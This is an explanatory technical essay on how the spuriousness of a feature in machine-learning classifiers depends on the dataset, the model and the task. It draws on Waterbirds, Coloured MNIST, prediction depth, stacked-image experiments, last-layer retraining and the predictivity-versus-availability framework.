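# How the spuriousness of a feature depends on the dataset, the model and the task

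## What makes a feature spurious

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns to label inputs, such as photographs or sentences, from examples with known labels. A feature is any property of an input that could help predict its label, such as a colour, a word or the background of a picture. Core features are the ones the task's designers want the model to use. A spurious feature also correlates with the label in the training data, but the designers do not want the model to use it. Models often depend on spurious features anyway, because training favours whatever predicts the label in the training examples, and they make mistakes once the correlation weakens or reverses. Researchers also call this dependence shortcut learning.

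Spurious correlations also mislead large recent models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) lists 124 that affect large vision-language models, which process images and text together. In one, a model wrongly classifies a person as wet because the person is near a lake.

### Waterbirds

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each onto a new background. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one, yet a rule that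 used only the background would label about 95% of the training images correctly.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model that has the lowest average error on the training data. Rare combinations count for little in an average. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still score almost 99%. To expose such failures, Sagawa and colleagues sorted the images into four groups, each with one label and one background, and looked at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If $\ell$ is the error on an example, $P$ the distribution of the training data and $P_g$ the distribution within group $g$, the two yardsticks are

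$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] \qquad\qquad \text{worst group: } \max_{g}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell].$$

A ResNet-50 (a common image network) trained in the standard way classified the training images perfectly in all four groups. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group, because it had fitted the few exceptions in its training data without learning to handle new ones.

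The one planned difference between the training and test images is that each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the test images. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. Under this shift, the accuracy of a rule based on the background falls from 95% to 50%. The 97.3% average understates the effect of the shift, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their share of the training set when they computed it.

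### Rival definitions

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The two quantities move together by coincidence, or because something else drives both, and changing one would not change the other. Some machine-learning authors use the term in this sense. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a picture of a boat, where the blue background is statistically but not causally connected to the task. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it.

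*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different distribution. In one example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Tests on similar pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. On pictures where location no longer predicted the category, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned to use location.

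A formal version of this idea appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and let $y$ be the label. The spurious part satisfies

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". During training it adds information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it adds none. Read strictly, this leaves out Waterbirds. A bird's species settles its label, so for anyone who knows the species the background adds nothing even in training. The definition fits Waterbirds only if the picture of the bird leaves some doubt about the species, or if the model cannot read it well.

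The same features are often spurious under both the causal definition and the shift definition, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They call a correlation spurious if we cannot expect it to stay the same in later data. Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ has a coefficient of 1 at any noise level. The best prediction from $X_2$ has the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, so the coefficient rises from about 0.95 to 0.98 as $\sigma^2$ goes from 10 to 20. More generally, a predictor that stays optimal under every intervention they allow must use only the direct causes of $Y$, so the two definitions agree for someone who wants protection against all of those interventions.

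*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the peak brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is a stable natural pattern, and a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well. Under the definition based on distribution shift, the correlation is spurious only if the model has to work somewhere the pattern fails.

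Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field still has no unified formal definition. Beside the causal and shift definitions they list one that equates shortcuts with brittle features, those that tiny adversarial changes to an input can disturb. Their own proposal includes the model. Applied to Waterbirds, it works as follows:

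- Take pairs of images with the same type of bird on different backgrounds. Score each pair 1 if the model gives both images the same label and 0 if it does not, then subtract 1, because the true labels agree. Call the average $S_{\text{background}}$.
- Take pairs with different types of bird on the same background. Score them the same way and subtract 0, because the true labels differ. Call the average $S_{\text{bird}}$.
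- The shortcut bias is $(S_{\text{bird}} - S_{\text{background}})/2$.

A model that uses only the background scores $-1$ on the same-bird pairs and $1$ on the same-background pairs, for a bias of 1. A model that uses only the bird scores 0 on both, for a bias of 0. By this definition, the background is a shortcut feature for the first model but not the second, even though the images are identical.

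### Four reasons for calling a correlation bad

Bell and Wang also examined how researchers use the word "spurious". They searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, drew 200 at random from the 713 they found, kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 that other papers often cite. In these 65 papers they identified four "pragmatic frames", or working reasons for rejecting a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to unseen data, a human would not use it, or it is socially or ethically harmful. Each reason depends on something outside the dataset.

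Whether a feature is relevant depends on how the task is stated. In Waterbirds, the background is assumed to have no bearing on the type of bird. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), which uses Waterbirds to explain the problem, describes spurious attributes as "not truly predictive" of the label, although the background predicts it very well in the training set. The word "truly" reflects a judgement about what the task is. Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph from the image collection ImageNet in which an angler poses with a tench, a kind of fish. The person is irrelevant only because "tench" is one of the 1,000 labels and "angler" is not.

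Judging a feature by its generalisability requires naming the data to which the model should generalise, and Bell and Wang found that authors rarely do this. No function works on every conceivable distribution, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. Even limiting the requirement to "natural" shifts leaves a choice of data, since a feature may generalise to pictures from another city but not to pictures from another continent.

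Judging features by human-likeness requires a settled account of how people see. Bell and Wang point out that most of the evidence psychologists have gathered comes from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, and that some findings about visual perception differ in other populations. Many developers also want systems that outperform people, for instance in medical diagnosis, and banning cues that people miss would make that harder.

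A correlation can be considered spurious because it is harmful, even if it is stable. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men. A text-to-image model that draws them that way reproduces a real pattern, but people can still reasonably object that it reinforces a stereotype.

A model that forecasts tides from the brightness of the night is judged differently under each of the four criteria. Brightness is relevant if the model only needs to forecast tides, but irrelevant if it is meant to represent what causes them. The correlation generalises to other months on the same dark coast, but not to cloudy nights or to a harbour with new floodlights. Using brightness is fairly human-like, because people have long judged tides by the moon, though a modern harbour master would consult a tide table. It offends no social norm, and the only likely harm comes from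 relying on a bad forecast. The correlation is non-causal in every case, but this does not determine any of the four judgements.

### Data, model and task

The definitions combine three questions that are easier to answer separately: whether the feature's correlation with the label holds in this dataset but changes in deployment, whether this model can and does extract the feature, and whether the task permits using it.

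Coloured MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits, lets an experimenter set the correlation between colour and label directly. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random in a quarter of cases. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. The digit matches the label 75% of the time in all three. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but is misleading in the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions in which colour has the stable relation to the label and the digit does not. Under the shift definition, the spurious feature is colour in the original dataset and the digit in these versions.

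Whether a model relies on colour depends on the model as well as the dataset. A simple neural network with standard training scored 87.4% on the original training sets and 17.1% on the test set, because it classified mainly by colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a network on greyscale copies of the images. It scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing, close to the ceiling of 75% that the flipped labels impose. The correlation between colour and label in the dataset was as strong as before, but the greyscale network could not use it. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, cite this case against measuring the problem by the strength of the correlation alone. They add two factors that depend on the model: how hard the spurious attribute is for it to learn, and how hard the intended label is for it to learn.

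A network's design can make a feature unusable, much as removing colour from the input does. The network that sorted stars and moons by location was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut.

Models that can extract a feature may still differ in how much they rely on it, depending partly on how they were trained. Reliance is how much a trained model's outputs change when the feature is altered or removed. Li and colleagues found on Coloured MNIST that training on smaller batches of examples reduced the bias towards colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on the worst group had gone through the training set 300 times, but the same kind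 of network scored 6.7% after a single pass. Some of that gap may come from label imbalance rather than the background, because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images and a barely trained network may favour the more common label.

People decide whether the task permits a feature. The Waterbirds labels follow species, so the background doesn't count as a valid feature in that benchmark. The maker of a birdwatching app might well want the model to use habitat, because a bird on open sea is probably a seabird. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network could not infer from the pictures of stars and moons that shape was the property that mattered. People sometimes exclude a feature because of a social norm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, about 95% of the blond people are women, and models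 that learn to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Researchers treat gender as the spurious feature there because it is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that this correlation does much representational harm.

### The case for a fixed definition

Someone who uses the statistical definition will object that spuriousness does not depend on the model. If "spurious" means non-causal, a feature's status depends on how the labels arise in the world, which is fixed before any network is trained. A mallard moved from a pond to a forest is still a waterbird, whichever network classifies the picture. Colour is therefore spurious for the greyscale network too, and only the harm differs. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction, although it starts from a shift definition. In that paper, the training and test data determine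 whether a feature is spurious, and the model determines whether it is harmful or benign. The practical advantage of this usage is that an auditor can list suspect features before any model exists, and keep a feature that today's model ignores on the list for the next one.

The causal facts are hard to establish, because a fixed set of photographs seldom reveals them and they can depend on what the label records. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students disagree about this. One reports the view that in digit recognition the pixels are an effect, because the writer thought of the digit first. The other replies that people made the labels by looking at the pixels, so the pixels are the cause. If the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy, the image does not cause the label. Changing what the label records can therefore change whether the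 input causes it, so the fixed definition still depends partly on the task.

The objection is right that, under a causal definition, whether a feature is spurious does not depend on the model. The contrast between the colour and greyscale networks can then be described as a difference in how much harm the feature does. Either way, their test accuracies of 17.1% and 73.0% respectively still need to be explained.

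## A white patch that misleads one network and not another

The greyscale network did not use colour because its images contained none. Two networks can also use different features when they receive identical images. In the account of Murali and colleagues, who separate harmful from benign spurious features, this happens because a network comes to depend on a spurious feature when that feature is easier for it to learn than the core one.

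### Harm as a difference in difficulty

Let $\Psi_M^{P}(X,y)$ be the difficulty that model $M$ has in predicting the label $y$ from the input $X$ on data with distribution $P$. If $P_{tr}$ is the training distribution, a spurious feature $s$ is harmful for $M$ if and only if

$$\Psi_M^{P_{tr}}(X,y) \;<\; \Psi_M^{P_{tr}}(X,y \mid \text{do}(s)).$$

The term do($s$), borrowed from the study of causation, stands for an intervention that breaks the link between the feature and the label. The definition therefore compares the training task with and without this correlation. If the task is easier for the model with the correlation, the feature is harmful for that model, and otherwise it is benign. *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, an earlier version of the work, used the word "shortcut" only for spurious features that are easier than the core ones.

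In their example, a network sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. In the training images, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test images, the patch appears at random. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with separate weights for every pixel position, can learn the label from the corner alone, and will then do badly on the test images. A Deep Sets model cuts the image into tiles, processes each one separately and combines the results without regard to order. Moving the white tile from left to right leaves the collection of tiles unchanged, so the corner cannot affect the model's answer. Placing the patches at random during training would make the task harder for the MLP and change nothing for the Deep Sets model, so by the definition the patch is harmful for the MLP and benign for the Deep Sets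 model.

Murali and colleagues give this case only as an illustration, not as one of their four experiments, and they report no accuracies for it. The result for the Deep Sets model hardly needs an experiment because it follows from the design, but the result for the MLP is a prediction, though a very plausible one. The Deep Sets model is immune to the patch because it ignores where the tiles came from, but it therefore also loses the arrangement of the strokes, which helps to tell one digit from another.

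In another of their illustrations, each even digit has a small composite number in the corner and each odd digit has a small prime. A network's design doesn't prevent it from using this cue, but telling primes from composites is hard, so they expect the network to ignore it. Whether the cue counts as spurious here depends entirely on how hard it is for the network to learn, and someone has to measure that.

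### Prediction depth

The measure that Murali and colleagues use comes from Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. Prediction depth estimates how many layers a trained network needs before its answer for a given image is settled. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the numbers that each layer produces for each image. The raw input counts as layer 0.
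2. Do the same for the image in question.
3. At each layer, find the 30 training images whose numbers are closest to those of this image, and take the most common label among them.
4. Find the first layer from which this label agrees with the network's final answer, there and at every later layer. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

Suppose the network predicts "cow". The neighbours give "bird" at the input, "cow" after layer 1, "bird" after layer 2 and "cow" from layer 3 onwards. The prediction depth is 3, because the agreement at layer 1 did not last.

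Averaging the depths over many images measures the difficulty of a whole dataset. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, Baldock and colleagues found the lowest average for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), followed by photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same with a hundred classes), which is probably the order most people would guess. The depths also depend on the network, and they agreed more closely between ResNet-18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG16 and an MLP.

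Murali and colleagues connect prediction depth to usable information. The ordinary mutual information between images and labels stays the same if someone encrypts the images without loss, although no practical model could then classify them. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of models can extract. For an image $x$ with label $y$ it is

$$\log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y),$$

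where $g'$ is a model from the family trained on the images, $g$ is one trained on blank inputs, and each term uses the probability that the model gives to the true label. Murali and colleagues prove that if a spurious feature lowers prediction depths by enough, the dataset with the feature contains more usable information than the dataset without it. The proof needs several assumptions, including limits on how fast the information grows from one layer to the next.

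They checked this on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, by adding a white patch whose position depended on the class. The patch cut the mean prediction depth in VGG16 from 5.25 to 1.06 and raised the usable information. The network trained with patches scored about 8% on the original images, slightly worse than guessing, while one trained without them scored about 98%. This comparison comes close to measuring both sides of the definition, although it removes the patch instead of placing it at random.

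### Stacked images

Murali and colleagues directly compared easy and hard spurious features by stacking pairs of images like the halves of a domino. The bottom half is the core feature and the top half is the spurious one. Each half has two classes, such as coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, or aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. The classes of the two halves always match in training, so either half is enough to predict the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images, then measured its accuracy on test images with the top half replaced by zeros, which left only the core feature. The results are averages over four training runs, with mean prediction depths in brackets.

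| Core half | Spurious half | Accuracy, both halves | Accuracy, core half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 99.12% | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.95% | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (5) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 98.91% | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (5) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97% | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| MNIST (2.2) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 99.74% | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
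| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST with patch (1.1) | 99.97% | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

The correlation is perfect in every row, so its strength cannot explain these differences. With photographs on top, the network classified the clothes on their own almost perfectly, but with digits on top it did no better than chance. Accuracy with both halves was about 99% or higher in every case, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the problem.

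The depths describe each dataset on its own, so the ranking is a real prediction about the stacked images. The prediction may be slightly imprecise, because the paper gives the same depths alongside its VGG16 experiment, and they may not come from ResNet-18.

In the last row, accuracy on the digits alone was 68.78%, though it should have fallen to about 50% because the patch is easier than the digits. Murali and colleagues point out that the two halves are close in difficulty, with mean depths that differ by only 1.1, compared with 1.7 and 2.8 in the other rows with an easier spurious half. Runs that started from different random weights ended up using different features, so the 68.78% is an average over networks that behave differently and does not represent a typical one. The researchers also conjecture that training can reach a wider variety of solutions when the features are close in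 difficulty, but they have no evidence for this.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar results for features of text. In one test, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, and then classified Spanish prose and English code by language rather than by whether they were code. Across 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, a single strength score for each feature predicted which one the model would use in 92.4% of held-out pairs. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model used, much as in the last row of the table.

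However, the strengths depended on the training method. Simple linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations produced a ranking only loosely related to the one from training the whole model. The post's author gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

### When the correlation has exceptions

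Most real correlations are imperfect, and difficulty is then a much weaker predictor of how far a model will rely on a feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits in five classes and varied how often the colour matched the class. Worst-group accuracy was 94.5% without a correlation, 85.1% when colour matched the class 80% of the time, 66.0% at 90%, 40.8% at 95% and zero at 99.5%. Colour is equally easy to see in all of these datasets. The definition allows for the change, since $\Psi$ depends on the training data, but an inequality can only classify a feature as harmful or benign. It would probably classify colour as harmful at all four correlation levels, though worst-group accuracy drops by only about nine percentage points at the weakest and falls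 to zero at the strongest.

They also reversed Waterbirds, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the spurious feature:

| Correlation in training | Worst group, naming the bird | Worst group, naming the background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 36.1% |

The two features misled the network about equally. This is hard to reconcile with Murali and colleagues' informal rule that only spurious features easier than the core feature do harm, because the bird and the background cannot each be easier than the other. The rule could still hold if the two are almost equally difficult for this network. The formal definition fits the result better, because two cues together can make a task easier than either one alone, so each can count as harmful when the other is the core feature. The rule and the formula are therefore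 not equivalent, although the paper uses them as if they were.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) separately varied how hard the spurious feature was to learn and how strongly it correlated with the core feature. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature is the product of certain entries, and the spurious feature is the product of fewer, different entries, which makes it easier to learn. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. The delay hardly changed as the correlation increased up to a threshold, then rose sharply. With unlimited fresh examples, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly when the two features agreed 99% of the time. On datasets of limited size, slower learning was associated with worse final performance. An easy spurious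 feature may therefore do lasting harm if the dataset is small, but only slow learning down if it is very large.

The LessWrong experiments suggest the same conclusion, because what mattered was the number of counterexamples in the training data rather than their share of it. Deng, Yang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in a theoretical study of a two-layer convolutional network, where a spurious feature dominates training when group sizes are unequal and the feature is easy to learn.

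### Early peaks as a warning

Murali and colleagues also propose using prediction depth to detect when a network relies on a very easy feature. Such a network's predictions for many images should be fixed within the first few layers, producing a peak at low depths. In their experiments, these peaks appeared within two passes through the training data. One dataset paired cows with grass and birds with water in 90% of the training images. A ResNet-18 trained on it had a peak at the first layer and scored only 59.9% on test images with the pairing reversed. When they balanced the training data, the depths moved towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. They also used the method to identify chest drains as an easy feature in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

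An early peak can come from an easy core feature as well as an easy spurious one. MNIST digits have a mean depth of 2.2 with nothing spurious added, because recognising them is easy. Murali and colleagues therefore treat a peak as grounds for suspicion, especially when the task is hard even for people, and follow it up with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Someone who knows the task then has to judge whether the highlighted part is relevant to it. Detecting pneumonia takes training, so a prediction settled in the first few layers is worth checking, but a network that tells 0 from 1 equally early may be using the features it was meant to use.

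A spurious feature of moderate difficulty might also produce no early peak, even if it is easier than a very hard core feature. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove for the setting they analyse that a network's outputs early in training can separate out the examples with spurious features. This doesn't hold in general, because Qiu and colleagues found that when the spurious and core features were both built up from simple parts to complex ones, the network learned them at the same time. Methods that rely on an early, purely spurious phase could then fail completely.

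### What a network encodes and what its output layer uses

The network that scored 50.75% on clothes alone may have learned to recognise the clothes even though it did not use them. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that blanking half of an image is an imperfect test because the blank is itself a cue. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, and an empty top half has fewer still, so a network may treat every blank as a 1. It would then put all the images in one class and score 50%, even if it had learned to tell coats from dresses.

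In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) test whether a network has encoded the core feature separately from whether its predictions use it. Most of the network's layers form a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers. The last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Izmailov and colleagues keep the extractor fixed, replace the last layer and train the new one on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. If the new layer does well on the worst group, the extractor must already have encoded the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can use.

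On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a network with standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%. They applied the same procedure to a network trained with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues designed to minimise the error on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% before and 90.0% after. The two training methods had produced about equally good feature extractors, and the networks differed almost entirely in how the last layer weighted the features.

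Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a network trained on Waterbirds with no exceptions to the correlation between bird and background. It scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its score for each class was close to the sum of the scores it gave to the bird alone and to the background alone. A misleading background could therefore outweigh the bird without erasing the information about it.

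Waterbirds is an easy test, however, because these networks had already trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained network, trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, and still reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch, retraining the last layer raised its worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. Much of the pretrained networks' knowledge of birds had therefore come from ImageNet. But on the CelebA hair-colour task, the same retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 39.8% to 85.0%, so that network had learned a good deal about hair from the dataset.

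Results are harder to interpret when the correlation is perfect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on stacked images whose two halves were perfectly correlated. The networks scored 0% on the worst group, but with a new last layer they could classify the core half accurately when it showed digits or clothes. Networks trained only on the spurious top half, then given a new last layer in the same way, reached 92.5% on the digits and 92.1% on the clothes. For the clothes, this was about as good as the networks trained on both halves, so their success may reflect general-purpose image features and not anything they had learned about clothes. For the digits, the networks trained on both halves did clearly better, at 99%.

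Retraining the last layer only partly restores accuracy on photographs. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), it raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12% after training on perfectly matched digits and CIFAR photographs, compared with a baseline of 87.75%. Some of the missing information may still exist earlier in the network. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last one on data from a new distribution. Failing to recover the core feature from the last layer therefore does not prove that the network never encoded it.

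If the extractor encodes the necessary information, retraining only the last layer can change whether a spurious feature misleads the network. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated why this helps even when the held-out images are not fully balanced. Retraining gave large improvements when the held-out images had better group balance than the training set, and none when the balance was the same, so the composition of the data mattered for the last layer much as it had for the whole network. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial hypothesis that the benefit came from using images the extractor had not already fitted.

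The scale of the extracted features matters too. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study the usual kind of last layer, which separates the classes with the smallest weights it can. They show that this amounts to minimising

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features in direction $k$ and $v_k$ measures how much the classifier uses that direction. Directions in which the features vary widely are cheap to use, whether or not they belong to the task. Whitening rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the discount. In simulated data, Holstege and colleagues stretched a spurious feature to five times its normal scale and made it agree with the label 90% of the time. The standard classifier relied on it heavily. After whitening,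 worst-group accuracy was almost perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. The spurious feature predicted the label equally well in both cases, but whitening had made it less available to the classifier.

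## Two artificial features that differ in how easily they are extracted

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) designed artificial datasets in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

### Simplicity bias

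Earlier experiments had shown that networks often favour simple features over complex ones that predict the label equally well or better, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built inputs from 50 features. One feature separated the two classes at a single threshold. The classes alternated in five bands along each of the other features, so a classifier needed four thresholds to separate them. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of chosen features across the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the complex ones left accuracy unchanged. Networks relied only on the simple feature even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and any one of the complex features could have given 100%.

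Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which several cues always agreed, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. In pictures of simple shapes, a fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost perfectly. They scored about 33% on shape, scale and orientation, which is chance with three classes. A ResNet-20 also relied mainly on colour but learned a little about the other cues. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. Such different designs are unlikely to rely on the same cues by accident, so the bias probably comes partly from the cues themselves and from ordinary training.

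### Setting predictivity and availability

In the datasets of Hermann and colleagues, each example has a label $y$ of −1 or +1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. They draw the numbers from a normal distribution that depends on the label:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma \\ \sigma & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

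Each feature therefore varies around a mean of $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and $\sigma$ is the correlation between the two features within a class. The predictivity $\rho$ of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. Choosing $\rho$ fixes the mean:

$$\mu = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho - 1),$$

where erf is the error function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 requires 1.04.

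The network does not receive $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The amplification $\alpha$ sets how much of the input's variation comes from each feature. Raising $\alpha_s$ adds no information about the label, because a classifier could undo the change by dividing by $\alpha_s$. Availability also depends on nesting, $\eta$, which is the number of random network layers that a feature passes through before it enters the input. More layers make the original value harder to recover. Most of the experiments use no nesting and vary only the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$.

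Hermann and colleagues call the more available, less predictive feature the shortcut. It is not necessarily spurious, because nobody has decided that a model should avoid it.

### How much reliance is optimal

The most accurate classifier for these data adds the two features with weights proportional to

$$\mu_s - \sigma\mu_c \;\text{ (shortcut)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_c - \sigma\mu_s \;\text{ (core)}.$$

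Hermann and colleagues set the core feature's predictivity to 0.9 and the correlation to 0.6. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, its weight is 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28, or about 0.27, and the core feature's weight is 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04, or about 0.66. The same formulas give the other rows below.

| Shortcut predictivity | Optimal shortcut weight | Optimal core weight | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
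| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 92.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 90.7% |
| 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 90.0% |
| 0.70 | −0.24 | 0.97 | 90.6% |
| 0.60 | −0.52 | 1.13 | 92.4% |

The optimal shortcut weight reaches zero at a predictivity of about 0.78 and is negative below that, even though the shortcut still agrees with the label more often than not. This is because the features share much of their noise. A weak shortcut contains little information about the label but a good deal about the noise in the core feature, so subtracting some of the shortcut from the core feature makes the core feature more accurate. If the features were uncorrelated within each class, the optimal weights would be the means, which at a predictivity of 0.85 are 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature.

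Some reliance on the shortcut can therefore be right, and the amount depends on the dataset. To allow for this, Hermann and colleagues compare each network with the optimal classifier. They test both on 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of $z_s$ and $z_c$, including many where the two features disagree. If $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 when the model assigns point $i$ to the positive class and 0 otherwise,

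$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big| \right),$$

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature and 0 for one that uses both equally. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier has a reliance of roughly −0.7. A network that used both features equally would thus have a bias of about 0.7, so bias can be positive even when the shortcut does not dominate.

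A bias of zero also does not guarantee robustness. The optimal classifier at 0.85 has an accuracy of 90.7%, less than one percentage point above that of a classifier that ignores the shortcut. If the shortcut's relation to the label reversed after training and everything else stayed the same, the optimal classifier's accuracy would fall to about 75%, while the other classifier would still score 90%.

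### What the networks learned

The standard network in these experiments was a multilayer perceptron with eight layers of 128 units, trained on 3,200 examples. When the two features were equally predictive, the network relied mainly on the more available one. Amplifying the shortcut made it more available, and with enough amplification the network relied mainly on it even when the core feature was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8.

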